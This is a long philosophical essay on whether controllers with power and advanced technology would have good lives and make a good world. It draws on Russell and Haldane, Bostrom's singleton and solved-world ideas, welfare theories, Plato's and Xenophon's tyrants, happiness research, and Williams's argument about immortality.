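# Do power and technology guarantee a good future? Control, lives worth living, and the reach of an agent's goals

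## What it means to control the future and to have a life worth living

Whether power and advanced technology lead to a good future is a question in ethics and political philosophy, and it also depends on the theory of welfare, the study of how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Many people find it natural to answer yes, for reasons that combine claims about psychology and politics with claims about value. They reason that a group that decides what happens, and has the tools to carry out its decisions, could end hunger and disease, and that it would be strange for such a group to choose bad lives for itself or a bad world for everyone else. Someone could accept some of these claims and reject the rest.

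Shortly after the First World War, two British writers disagreed about whether science would lead to a good future. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane (1923), in *Daedalus or Science and the Future*, forecast windmills that store power as liquid hydrogen, proteins made from coal and atmospheric nitrogen, and children grown outside the womb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924), in *Icarus or The Future of Science*, replied that he would like to agree with this attractive picture, but that long experience of governments had made him sceptical. He feared that science would "promote the power of dominant groups" rather than make people happy.

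Russell's reasons were partly psychological. He wrote that control over nature would make people happier if they were rational, but that their instincts fit older conditions. Wolves need a strong hunger because food is hard to get, and dogs, which inherited that hunger, overeat when their owners let them. People inherited strong instincts for power and rivalry, and Russell expected that once science made fighting easier, they would fight too much, satisfying more of their desires but leaving themselves worse off.

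Russell also argued that science helps the holders of power achieve their purposes, so it does good if those purposes are good and harm if they are bad. He thought that they were mostly bad in his day, because rivalry between nations drove them. Industrial countries had used their extra productivity first to support larger populations, then for comfort, and finally for war. He did not expect technology to improve these motives. He joked that a secret society of physiologists could kidnap the world's rulers and inject them with benevolence, but the physiologists would have to inject themselves first. Otherwise they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by making soldiers more ferocious.

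Haldane was less cheerful than Russell made him sound. He wrote that the prospect is hopeful only if mankind can adjust its morality to its powers. He considered the objection that people with science are like a baby with a box of matches, and answered that applied science magnifies injustices until ordinary people find them intolerable and end them. His main example was war. Idealists had failed for centuries to stop it, and then it became so destructive that governments founded the League of Nations. Both men thought that science amplifies what people already do, for good or ill, but Haldane expected the worst results to provoke their own correction. Russell's limited hope was that one group (he suggested the United States) would dominate the rest and set up a world government, which would be cruel at first and grow milder as its rulers came to feel secure, though he added that even this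 might be worse than the collapse of civilisation.

Some evidence supports Haldane's mechanism. In *What is a Singleton?*, Nick Bostrom (2005) observes that the two most ambitious attempts at a limited world government, the League of Nations and the United Nations, both grew out of world wars. But neither ended war, and the mechanism works only while the people who suffer from an injustice, or others who object to it, still have enough power to stop it. How much power they would keep depends on what kind of control the controllers have.

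### Control, influence and the singleton

The *future light cone* is all the places and times that a signal leaving here and now could ever reach. Nothing anyone does today can affect anything outside it, and cosmic expansion limits how far into space it extends. *Controllers* are the people, groups, states or artificial agents whose decisions determine what happens in a large part of the light cone.

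Controlling an outcome means deciding it, while influencing it means changing how likely it is. Russell's history of government includes an example from ancient empires, where a provincial governor decided almost everything himself. If he displeased the emperor, the emperor could respond only by fighting a civil war, which he might lose. On most matters, then, the emperor influenced the province but did not control it. Much of this influence became control once central governments could send orders by telegraph and troops by railway.

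A person can also have an enormous influence on the future while controlling very little of it. Haldane credited the scientists and inventors Black, Kekulé and Langley, whose work enlarged human power over nature, with forcing mankind to form the beginnings of an international government. None of them chose that result. The argument that power leads to a good future depends on control, because someone who only changes the odds may still get an outcome he hates.

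The most complete form of control is a *singleton*, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. This idea is broader than world government. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or a population of independent agents who had all come to accept the same values or the same self-enforcing moral code. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation were within reach. Several singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect each other.

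Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His main historical evidence is the growth of social organisation from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. That trend shows that the units have become larger, which is fairly weak evidence that only one will be left. Control of the future also doesn't require a singleton, since two rival powers could determine the future between them without either controlling it alone.

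The definition of a singleton does not specify its goals. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that they all share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. Judging whether a singleton is good for anybody requires an account of welfare.

### Three theories of welfare

According to *hedonism*, welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of suffering. According to the *desire-satisfaction theory*, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. According to the *objective-list theory*, some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person even if the person neither desires nor enjoys them.

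Russell's remarks on business suggest a life that the theories judge differently. He noted that two rival oil groups would make more money if they combined, but that combination "would take the zest out of life", because their owners want to win. Imagine a woman who runs one of these groups for forty years. She wants above all to beat the other group, and in the end she does. Most of her days are anxious and her triumphs are brief. She understands her industry better than anyone alive. She has no close friends, and her children avoid her.

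A hedonist adds up how her days felt and concludes that her life went badly. On the desire-satisfaction theory it went well, because she got what she wanted most. Defenders of that theory often count only some desires, such as those a person would have if fully informed. Her victory might then not count, if she would never have wanted it had she known what the forty years would be like. Philosophers also disagree about whether a fulfilled desire benefits someone who never learns of it. On an objective-list theory, her knowledge and achievement count in her favor and her lack of friendships counts against her. The verdict depends on how much weight each good gets, which the theory does not by itself specify.

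The bad things in a life are easy to overlook. *Pessimism and Procreation* points out that a theory which counts pleasure as good should count displeasure as bad, and that the same applies to satisfied and frustrated desires, knowledge and ignorance, and achievement and failure. It is then uncertain whether even ordinary lives contain more good than bad. Few people could say whether the small discomforts of hunger, over a lifetime, outweigh the pleasures of eating, and it would be surprising if people usually got what they wanted. Some philosophers disagree in part, holding that false beliefs and failed projects are bad only because of their consequences.

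### Lives worth living, worth starting and worth continuing

A *life worth living* is a life that contains more good than bad for the one who lives it, under whichever theory of welfare is used. This gives welfare a zero point, with lives worth living above it.

Thomas Nagel rejected this way of drawing the line. He held that experience itself is good, so a life can be worth living even when the bad things in it outweigh the good ones. In *The Neutrality of Life*, Andrew Y. Lee tests this view by asking how the value that life itself adds depends on the life's length. If the value grows in proportion to length, then an empty life that lasts forever, containing only neutral experiences of grey, has infinite value and is better than an excellent life of normal length. Suppose instead that every life gets the same bonus, whatever its length. To make a mildly bad life of 73 years worth living,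 the bonus must outweigh 73 years of net badness. But then a one-minute life that contains almost all of that badness is also worth living, although its average quality is about 38 million times worse. Lee argues that every other way of relating the value to length leads to one of these two results, and concludes that life itself is neutral.

The case of the empty life is less decisive than it looks, because hedonists have a similar problem with very long lives of tiny pleasures. Lee answers that nearly everyone agrees that pleasure is good, whereas the goodness of life itself is the point in dispute. I see no easy answer to the case of the one-minute life. This matters because advanced technology might make lives extremely long, and if Lee is right, length alone does nothing to make them good.

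Being glad to be alive is also different from having a life worth living. *Pessimism and Procreation* describes a sick man whose child wakes him to watch a meteor shower. He would have been better off asleep, even counting the beauty of the meteor shower, because he will now miss an equally beautiful sunrise, yet he is glad his child woke him. If people can approve of things that make them worse off, then surveys in which most people report satisfaction with their lives do not prove that those lives contain more good than bad. Likewise, controllers who say they are content may not have lives worth living.

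David Benatar, the best-known defender of the view that coming into existence is always a harm, distinguishes a life *worth starting* from a life *worth continuing*. Only someone who already exists has an interest in continuing to live, so a life could be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting. In *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, Leak (2026) examines two reasons Benatar gives for separating the two: death deprives a person of the good things in life, and it annihilates the person. Leak considers it unresolved whether Benatar's view implies that death is better than living on.

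*Every Conceivable Harm* restates the asymmetry behind Benatar's case against starting lives. Benatar holds that pain is bad and pleasure is good. He also holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys that good, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. He concludes that never existing has an advantage over existing (no pain), and existing has no advantage over never existing. He supports the asymmetry with common judgements, such as that people have a duty not to create miserable children but no duty to create happy ones. Thaddeus Metz offered a simpler explanation of that judgement, that people may create a life if and only if it would be worth continuing. Benatar replies that this only restates the judgement and leaves others unexplained, such as why people grieve for distant sufferers but not for the happy people absent from uninhabited islands.

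Mogensen (2023) raises a stronger objection in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. It compares two lives, each with two periods. The first life has a mild pleasure in each period, worth 1 and 1, and no pain. Benatar accepts that such a life is no worse than never existing. The second has great happiness in the first period and mild suffering in the second, worth 5 and −1. The second life seems better than the first. If it is, it cannot be worse than never existing, even though it contains pain. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would apparently have to deny that it can ever be better for someone to suffer at one time for the sake of greater happiness at another, and this denial is very hard to believe.

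The distinction between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing holds even if the asymmetry is false. Controllers deciding whether to create a new population need to know whether those lives would be worth starting, while people already living in a bad future need to know whether their own are worth continuing.

### Good for the controllers, for everyone, and overall

People who call a future good may mean that it is good for its controllers, that it is good for everyone in it, or that it is good overall. A future can be good in one of these senses without being good in another.

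Russell imagined a state whose physicians give the children of the powerful a disposition to command and the children of workers a disposition to obey. The rulers might flourish, but whether the workers do depends on the theory of welfare. They may be well off if welfare is getting what one wants, since they may want exactly what they get. They fare worse if welfare is an objective list of goods that includes autonomy. "Everyone" also includes animals. American farms produced nearly 9 billion broiler chickens in 2007, and writers on animal welfare disagree about whether those birds have lives worth living.

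A future's overall value is judged from no particular individual's point of view. Mogensen counts every being that matters morally in its own right, which includes animals and might include digital minds. Methods differ for combining these lives into a single verdict. Total utilitarians add up the welfare in every life. If a hundred people have a welfare of 10 each and ten people have −20 each, the total is 800, so the future is good overall, though terrible for ten people. Critical-level utilitarians subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding. If that amount is 5, a thousand people with a welfare of 3 contribute 1,000 × (3 − 5) = −2,000. Each of them has a life worth living, but on this view it would have been better, other things equal, if none of them had existed.

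### The inference in five steps

The natural thought that controllers with advanced technology will have good lives and make a good world relies on five claims:

- (a) Getting what one wants makes one's life good.
- (b) Those who gain power will be capable of good lives and will spend resources on them.
- (c) What they want lies within their reach.
- (d) Others will share in the benefit.
- (e) Someone can undo the mistakes.

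Russell's example of overeating dogs challenges claim (a). Claim (b) is easy to overlook because all past rulers were human. An artificial agent without feelings might have no life that could go well or badly. Many philosophers think that only beings with feelings matter morally in their own right, though some hold that having preferences is enough. Even a ruler who could live well might devote everything to rivalry. Claim (c) depends on the *reach of a goal*, meaning how much of the universe must be a certain way for the goal to succeed. A wish for a quiet garden has a short reach, while a wish that no one anywhere suffer has a very long one.

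Haldane and Russell disagreed mainly about the last two claims. Russell's hope that secure rulers grow less tyrannical is a version of (d). Haldane's hope that people will end intolerable injustices is a version of (e). Bostrom points out that neighbours can overtake or invade a badly run state, and its people can emigrate, but a singleton has no neighbours.

Claims (a) to (c) concern only the controllers' own lives. Claim (d) is needed to extend them to everyone else, and (e) is needed to rule out an early error spoiling the rest of the future. Even together, the five claims don't settle how to weigh one life against another in an overall verdict. Seven cases test these claims, beginning with Plato's tyrant, who can do whatever he pleases, and ending with an agent whose goal covers the whole universe.

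## The ruler who can do as he pleases

Greek philosophers asked whether anyone should envy a tyrant, a man who held sole power without a lawful claim to it and could kill, banish or rob anyone he chose. Plato and Xenophon each argued that such a man has a bad life. The tyrants they knew of relied on walls and spearmen rather than advanced technology, so some of their arguments may apply only to rulers who are vulnerable to assassination.

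### Doing what one sees fit and doing what one wants

Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925) starts with rhetoric and turns into a dispute about how to live. Polus, a teacher of rhetoric, admires orators because, like despots, they can kill, rob or exile anyone they please. Socrates replies that orators and despots have the least power of anyone in their cities, because they do whatever they think best but almost nothing that they want.

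Polus finds this monstrous, but he accepts each step of the argument for it. Both men agree that power is good for whoever has it. Socrates says that when people do one thing for the sake of another, they want the second thing. A patient wants health, not the unpleasant medicine, and a merchant wants wealth, not the dangers of the voyage. Killing, exile and confiscation are neither good nor bad in themselves, and a ruler resorts to them because he expects to be better off. So he wants the good he expects from them. If the killing leaves him worse off, he has done what he saw fit without getting what he wanted. And if power is good for its holder, being able to do what he sees fit is not great power when it leaves him worse off.

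Socrates' argument is weakest in its use of the word "want". Suppose a king drinks poisoned wine that he believes is harmless. He wanted the cup in the sense that he reached for it, but not in the sense that he would have taken it had he known about the poison. Socrates relies on the second sense, and Polus could have insisted on the first. Polus could also have denied that people always act for their own good, since some act for their children and others do what they know is bad for them. But neither objection supports the view that power guarantees a good life, since the king got the cup he chose and it killed him.

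Advanced technology would prevent many such mistakes, but mainly mistakes about means. A ruler with excellent physicians and forecasters would seldom drink poison by accident. He could still be wrong about ends. He might want above all to be feared, achieve it, and gain nothing from it. Hedonists and objective-list theorists can allow for this case, but a desire-satisfaction theorist who counts every desire cannot. On that theory, Socrates' argument applies only to badly informed rulers.

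Socrates imagines hiding a dagger under his arm in a crowded market and announcing that he has a despot's power, since anyone he picks will die at once. Polus objects that a man who did this would be punished. Socrates takes this as an admission that the power to kill at will is worth having only when it benefits the killer. That is fair, but Polus's objection does not apply to an absolute ruler, whom nobody can punish.

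Polus then gives the example of a real ruler, Archelaus of Macedonia. As Plato has Polus tell it, Archelaus was a slave woman's son with no right to the throne. He got his uncle and cousin drunk, carried them off by night and murdered them. Then he drowned his brother, a boy of about seven, in a well, and told the boy's mother that he had fallen in while chasing a goose. Archelaus ruled for some fourteen years and hosted Euripides at his court. Polus thinks that almost any Athenian would change places with Archelaus. He also compares two men who plot to become tyrant. One succeeds and lives as he likes, and the other is caught and dies after long torture. Polus laughs when Socrates answers that neither is happy, but that the successful one is more wretched.

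Socrates' proof depends on Polus granting that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it, even though Polus thinks suffering it is worse. Socrates gets him to agree that whatever is more shameful must be either more painful or more harmful. Wrongdoers do not feel more pain than their victims, so wrongdoing must be more harmful, and nobody would prefer it. But Socrates never specifies who is harmed. If murder is shameful because of what it does to the victims and the city, Polus can accept every premise and still hold that Archelaus did well for himself.

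### Callicles and the case for large desires

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles, an Athenian active in politics, thinks Polus lost the argument because he was too embarrassed to say what he believed. Callicles defends the tyrant's life without conceding that anything about it is shameful. He says that by nature the stronger get more than the weaker, as people can see among animals and between states. The weak majority, he says, invented the rule of equal shares to protect themselves, and they praise self-restraint because they are ashamed that they can't satisfy their own desires. In his view, a man who lives well lets his desires grow as large as possible and has the courage and intelligence to satisfy them. If such a man were born a king, restraining himself would mean making the law and the talk of the crowd his master.

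This position is stronger than Polus's. It explains why people both condemn and envy tyrants. Callicles also praises more than brute force, since his superior man understands public affairs and carries out his plans without flinching. And when Socrates mentions the saying that those who want nothing are happy, Callicles reasonably replies that stones and corpses would then be extremely happy.

Socrates replies by comparing two men who fill jars with wine, honey and milk from sources that are scarce and hard to reach. One man's jars are sound, so he can rest once he has filled them, but the other's leak, and he must refill them day and night or suffer terribly. Callicles is unmoved. He replies that the man with full jars has no more pleasure to look forward to, and that a pleasant life consists in having as much as possible flow in.

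The picture of the leaking jars is persuasive in large part because what fills them is scarce. A ruler with advanced technology could have the jars refilled without effort, so he would lose nothing from a leak. But we can still doubt that endless refilling is worth much. Socrates raises this doubt by asking whether a man is happy if he itches and can scratch as much as he likes for his whole life. Callicles says yes, which is consistent with his hedonism.

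Socrates has two further arguments that pleasure is not the good. The first is that someone who drinks when thirsty feels pleasure and pain together, and both stop together, whereas nobody fares well and badly at the same time. A hedonist can answer that faring well depends on the balance of pleasure over pain, which allows a person to feel both at once. The second is that cowards enjoy an enemy's retreat at least as much as brave men do, so if pleasure made people good, cowards would be as good as the brave. This argument confuses being a good man with having a good life, but it works against Callicles because he admires courage. He protests that everyone knows some pleasures are better than others.

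Once Callicles concedes that some pleasures are better than others, he can no longer say that power is enough for a good life. A ruler can spend his life on the wrong pleasures, and Callicles agrees that telling them apart takes skill. But he could keep most of his view by saying that command, daring and achievement are good in themselves. His ruler would then need judgement as well as power, and nothing in the argument shows that a man with both would live badly.

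### The tyrant in the *Republic*

In Book IX of Plato's *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey in the 1930s), Socrates argues that the tyrant's own soul makes him miserable. One passion takes control of him, and many other appetites gather around it. He spends what he has, borrows, robs his parents and then robs temples. He is always a master or a slave to others, never a friend. His soul resembles a city under a tyrant, where the best part serves the worst and everyone lives in poverty and fear.

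This is a convincing portrait of a compulsive man, but not every ruler is compulsive. Archelaus, for example, planned his murders carefully. Plato connects character and office by claiming that a corrupt people makes a tyrant of the man with the greatest tyrant in his own soul, and that ruling makes him worse. This account of how people come to power may be true of many dictators, but it has little bearing on someone who inherits power, or on a committee.

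Socrates next argues from the ruler's situation rather than his character. A rich man who owns fifty slaves does not fear them, because the whole city would come to his defence. But if a god carried him off, with his family and his slaves, to a wilderness where no free person could help him, he would be terrified. He would have to flatter some of the slaves, make them promises and set them free, against his own wishes. If the god then surrounded him with neighbours who punished anyone claiming to be another man's master, he would live like a prisoner. Socrates says this is the tyrant's position. The example shows how much a master's safety depends on people he does not own, but this holds only while he has no other protection.

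Socrates then compares the pleasures of three lives, devoted to gain, honour and wisdom. Each man praises his own life, so Socrates asks who is qualified to judge. The philosopher has known the pleasures of gain since childhood and receives some honour, while the others have never known the pleasure of understanding. He also judges by argument, which is the philosopher's tool. Socrates concludes that we should accept the philosopher's verdict. But a philosopher has known gain and honour only in ordinary amounts. If experience qualifies a judge, someone who has never ruled cannot say how it feels to have a whole country at his disposal.

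Plato also argues that many bodily pleasures are only relief from pain. A man who rises from the bottom to the middle may believe he has reached the top, if he has never seen the top. This is a useful warning about relying on people's own reports, since they do misjudge how good their lives are compared with lives they have not tried. But relief still feels good, and a hedonist will count that feeling as a good. Plato's further claim, that knowledge fills the soul with something more real than food, depends on his metaphysics.

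Socrates ends by calculating that the king lives 729 times as pleasantly as the tyrant. He ranks five characters by their distance from reason: the king, the lover of honour, the oligarch, the democrat and the tyrant. Counting both ends, the oligarch is third from the king and the tyrant is third from the oligarch, so Socrates multiplies 3 by 3 to get 9. He treats 9 as the measure of a flat surface and cubes it to get the full distance, 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. He adds that the number suits human life, with its days and nights, and a year of 364½ days contains 729 of them, counting each day and each night.

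The calculation doesn't work as a measurement. Socrates counts the oligarch twice and gives no reason for multiplying the two threes. If the oligarch is counted once, the tyrant is fifth from the king, and 5 cubed is only 125. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart its members are. Shorey advises readers not to take the passage too seriously and quotes William Temple's view that it is a satire on mystical numbers.

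### What Hiero complains of, and what technology could fix

Xenophon's *Hiero* is an imaginary conversation, set around 474 BC, between the poet Simonides and Hiero, the ruler of Syracuse. Hiero has lived both as a private citizen and as a ruler, so he has the experience that Plato's philosopher lacks. Simonides lists the advantages of power: vast projects completed quickly, the best horses and weapons, splendid houses, many servants, and the means to reward friends and harm enemies. Hiero answers that the splendour deceives people.

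Some of his complaints are about ordinary pleasures. He cannot go to festivals because travelling is unsafe. He enjoys his meals less because he is suspicious of the food, and because he eats delicacies every day and has little to look forward to. Technology could deal with most of this. A machine could test his food, and he could watch any spectacle in safety, though not as an ordinary member of the crowd. Excess is harder to fix, unless he can change his own capacity for enjoyment.

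Hiero's larger complaint is danger. When Simonides says that soldiers on campaign post sentries and sleep soundly, Hiero replies that those sentries are themselves kept in check by the law. A despot hires his guards as farmers hire harvesters. He needs loyalty from them above all, but they could earn more in a moment by killing him than in years of service.

Machines that needed no pay would remove that temptation. But the ruler would still have to trust whoever built and maintained them, so he might come to fear his engineers instead of his guards. He would be safe if he could check the machines without relying on other people. This seems possible in principle, and it would also answer Plato's example of the slave-owner. Medicine could also cure the ruler's illnesses, but private citizens fall ill too, so a cure would make ruling better than private life only if he kept it for himself.

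Hiero also denies that he can benefit his friends, because those who receive the most from him are eager to get out of his sight. Xenophon has him complain that he can't tell love from fear or flattery, because nobody dares to refuse him. And he must fear the brave, the wise and the just, whose respect would mean most to him, since the brave might rebel, the wise might plot, and the people might prefer to be ruled by the just.

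With a reliable lie detector, he could find out who was sincere, though he might find that nobody was. He could also use drugs or training to make people adore him. A hedonist would say Hiero lacked nothing if he enjoyed the adoration and never doubted it. But Hiero wants affection from people who could have withheld it, and more control over their feelings can't give him that. It would help if some people could refuse him safely. But they would still have reason to flatter him if he could revoke their safety whenever he liked, so he would have to give up part of his power, and no invention could remove that logical requirement.

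The complaint applies best to a single ruler. The members of a ruling group could be friends, as long as none of them could destroy the rest. They might also become rivals, as Archelaus and his relatives did.

In Xenophon's *Hiero*, Simonides asks the tyrant Hiero why he does not give up ruling if it is so bad. Hiero answers that he cannot, because he could never repay everyone he has robbed, serve all the prison terms he has imposed, or give a life for each person he has killed. He says that if anyone benefits from hanging himself, a tyrant benefits most. Technology might make Hiero rich enough to repay the people he robbed, but it could not undo the killings.

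Simonides thinks Hiero has been ruling badly, and that if he spends his private fortune on the city and enriches his friends, people will love him and he will have nothing to fear. His advice is plausible about danger, since people have less reason to kill a ruler who makes them prosperous. It is less convincing about affection. Citizens might sincerely love a generous despot, but he would find it hard to know, because they would praise him whether they loved him or not.

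Xenophon invented the conversation, so it is not testimony. Even a real tyrant who talked this way would have a motive to exaggerate his misery, since a ruler is safer if his visitors think that nobody should want his job. Hiero's complaints show how absolute power could deprive its holder of some important goods, but we would have to study actual people to learn how often it does.

### Power, wealth and happiness among ordinary people

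Psychologists have studied milder forms of power. In *The Good Life of the Powerful* (2013), Yona Kifer and colleagues tested the cliché that power makes people miserable. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Power Helps You Live the Good Life*, they surveyed more than 350 people about how powerful they felt at work, with friends and in romantic relationships. The most powerful were 16% more satisfied with their lives than the least powerful, and 26% more satisfied with their jobs. The gap was smaller for friendships and romances. In experiments, giving people a sense of power made them feel truer to themselves, which made them happier.

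The percentages are hard to interpret because they compare the two ends of the sample and because satisfaction scales have no natural zero. On a scale of 1 to 7, a rise from 5 to 5.8 is 16%. If the same answers were numbered 0 to 6, the rise would be from 4 to 4.8, or 20%. Feeling powerful may also be partly an effect of doing well. Across five experiments with 715 people, Gan, Heller and Chen found in *The Power in Being Yourself* that people felt more powerful after recalling or imagining times when they were true to themselves.

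Studies of actual authority find a weaker link with satisfaction. *Small and negligible* (Bless and Granato, 2018) used a representative national survey and found that the number of people respondents supervised at work had only a very small relation to their satisfaction. A much larger body of research suggests that power does affect mood. *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues, 2025) combined 813 samples, with about 270,000 participants, to test the theory that power directs people towards rewards while a lack of it makes them watchful for threats. The evidence supported the theory, and power affected behaviour largely through people's feelings. But a ruler like Hiero has great power and also faces serious threats, and ordinary samples contain few people in that position.

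Research on income has better measurements. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalysed about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, who were prompted on their phones several times a day to record how they felt. Average happiness rose with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with roughly the same gain. Among the least happy 15 to 20%, the gains nearly stopped at about $100,000 a year, while among the happiest 30% they became larger above that level. Killingsworth and his colleagues suggest that money may not relieve the miseries that remain at higher incomes, such as bereavement or depression.

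All these effects are small. The correlation between happiness and log income was 0.09, so income accounted for less than 1% of the variation in happiness. Typical happiness was about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale at $250,000 than at $15,000. In the earlier survey data that Kahneman analysed with Angus Deaton, a fourfold difference in income had about as much effect on happiness as a weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache.

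Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, doubts that the gains level off, even for unhappy people. Killingsworth and his co-authors had taken the $100,000 threshold from the older study instead of estimating it from the new data. When Arslan estimated the shape of the curve from the data, a curve with a bend did not fit clearly better than a straight line. He also suggests that large incomes may have less predictable effects because some people, as Socrates might have expected, spend the money in ways that make them miserable.

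Neither analysis is much of a guide to immense wealth. Income doubles about four times between $15,000 and $250,000, and each doubling went with a little over one point of happiness. If that pattern continued, an income a million times larger than $250,000 would go with about 25 more points. This forecast is unreliable because the data are sparse even above $200,000.

One reason to doubt it is *hedonic adaptation*, people's tendency to return towards their earlier level of happiness after their lives improve or worsen. Plato's leaky jars are an early picture of it. In *Income and Well-Being*, Yu and Chen (2016) use adaptation to explain why positive feelings are hard to maintain. Among 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties, they found that higher income was associated with less negative emotion, but only having more than others was associated with more positive emotion. That would suit a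 ruler, who always has more than others. But the study did not follow the same people through a change of fortune, so it did not test adaptation.

Lotteries come closer to an experiment, because chance decides who wins. Arslan points to a lottery study by Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) as better able to identify causes than a survey taken at a single moment. They found that large prizes in Sweden raised winners' life satisfaction for more than a decade, with a smaller effect on day-to-day happiness. So people do not adapt fully to everything, and how much they adapt may depend on whether we measure their feelings or their judgments of their lives. The three theories of welfare also treat these measures differently. A hedonist cares most about the feelings, while an objective-list theorist would want to know what the winners did with the money.

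These results count against the general claim that power or money makes people unhappy. They are weak evidence about absolute rulers, who are rare and lie far outside the range of the data. Ambition and ruthlessness also help people to seize power, and those traits could affect happiness whether or not the power does. Ordinary power is also held under different conditions. A manager who supervises two hundred people can't have them killed, and they can resign. Her husband could leave her, her friends owe her nothing, and the police protect her and her staff from each other. She has most of the goods that Hiero said he had lost, so the happiness of people like her is little evidence of how he would feel without them.

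## A society that has solved its practical problems

Hiero's troubles came from ruling people who feared him and might kill him. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a future without such troubles, in which people develop superintelligent machines safely, govern them well and make good use of the wealth they produce. He then asks what point human life would have once nobody needed to do anything. This is the most favourable case for the view that technology leads to good lives, because it assumes that nearly everything has gone right.

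Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* explains that most older utopias still contain scarcity, sickness and death, and merely handle them better, for example by distributing goods fairly. In the book, Bostrom goes further in stages. After scarcity ends, people no longer need jobs. Then they reach what he calls *post-instrumentality*, where nobody needs to make an effort for any practical purpose. In the last stage, people can also reshape their own minds.

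### Shallow and deep redundancy

*Shallow redundancy* means that nobody has to work for a living. Retired people and heirs to fortunes already live this way, and they fill their days with exercise, study and looking after each other. *Deep redundancy* would remove the practical reasons for those activities too. Daniel S. Smith, writing in *The Times of Israel*, gives the example of Bill Gates, who does not have to work but still has to brush his teeth and go to the gym. Under deep redundancy, his teeth would already be clean, and a pill would keep him fitter than the gym does. A student could have a language written into her brain overnight. A father could still comfort his crying baby, but he wouldn't need to, because a machine could do it more patiently.

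In his review of the book, Calum Chace doubts that a solved world is possible, because solving one problem has always revealed several more. He prefers Kevin Kelly's idea of a *protopia*, a world that is already very good and gets a bit better every day. Chace may be right, but new problems would not make people useful again if machines were better at solving those too.

The argument that such lives would lack purpose starts from the fact that people do most things to achieve some result. A nurse changes a dressing so that a wound will heal. If a machine would heal the wound equally well without her, her effort makes no difference to the patient, and she can't sensibly change the dressing for his sake. In a solved world almost every activity would be like this, so people would have hardly any purposes left. Bostrom compares them to a greyhound that catches the mechanical lure and has no plans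 for it.

The claim that effort would make no difference is the weak step in the argument, because for some achievements the effort is part of the result. Nobody can run a marathon for someone else, and people still run marathons even though a car can cover the distance in half an hour. But most of those runners also have jobs and families that need them, so they are poor evidence that marathons alone could make a life worth living.

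A life could also have purposes and still be dull. Bostrom distinguishes boredom, a feeling, from being boring, a property of an activity or a life. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Someone who altered his brain so that counting grass thrilled him would never feel bored, but many people would still call his life boring. A hedonist would see no loss in such a life, while an objective-list theorist might think the man had missed almost everything worthwhile.

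### Williams's dilemma about endless life

Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that nobody has reason to want to live forever. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about a woman, EM, whose father tested an elixir of life on her in the sixteenth century. By Williams's count she is 342 and has been 42 for three hundred years. She is bored and cold, and everything that could happen to a woman of her character and make sense to her has already happened. She refuses another dose and dies.

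Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. A *conditional* desire is one that a person has on the assumption that she will go on living. Someone who wants to die may still want painkillers in the meantime. A *categorical* desire, such as the desire to finish a novel, gives her a reason to go on living. With this distinction, and with two conditions on a desirable immortality that John Danaher sets out in an article for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the argument has six steps:

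1. A person has reason to want an endless life only if she would remain the same person, and only if that life would let her satisfy the aims for which she wants to go on.
2. Her categorical desires supply those aims.
3. Over endless time, her character either stays much the same or keeps changing.
4. If it stays the same, she eventually does everything that someone like her could care about, her categorical desires run out, and she ends up like EM.
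5. If it changes enough to supply new desires forever, the later person either is not her or does not pursue what she now cares about.
6. So she has no reason to want an endless life.

John Martin Fischer's best-known reply, from 1994, is that a person with a fixed character need not run out of things to enjoy. Some pleasures are *self-exhausting*. A man who climbs a mountain to prove that he can may not want to do it again. Other pleasures, such as good meals, music and sex, are *repeatable*. According to a summary of the reply in Against Professional Philosophy (2020), people must space these pleasures out, since anyone would tire of the same meal every hour. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who had drunk water for sixty-two years and still loved it.

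Water is a bad example, because people enjoy it when they are thirsty, and Williams would call the desire for it conditional. The fact that a woman will always enjoy a drink does not show that she has a reason to stay alive for the next one. Fischer disagrees with Williams about this too. In *Life Is Good*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, he supposes that all his projects have run out and that his life has therefore become meaningless. He would still prefer that life to death if it contained pleasant experiences, just as a bored passenger on a long flight does not wish the plane would explode. Hedonists should agree with him. Williams's supporters can reply that the passenger has projects to return to after landing, and Fischer admits that extreme enough boredom would make life not worth choosing.

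Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also doubt that projects would run out. They mention curing diseases, since new diseases keep appearing, and reading novels, since people keep writing them. Under deep redundancy, machines would cure the diseases, so only the second example still holds. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think their opponents picture life as a library with a fixed number of books, but even a fixed library could be enormous. If a novel has 100,000 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000^100,000 = 10^400,000 possible texts. Nearly all are gibberish, but if one in 10^399,000 were worth reading, there would be 10^1,000 good novels. Someone who read one every second for a hundred trillion years would finish fewer than 10^22.

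An endless life would outlast this library, but most of the lives that technology might make possible would not. Shelly Kagan raises a better objection, that the millionth painting may be new but not in a way that still engages anyone. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that people value the experience of art as well as the information they get from it. I think this is right about some art and some people. As they point out, individuals differ greatly in how easily they get bored, whereas Williams made a claim about everyone.

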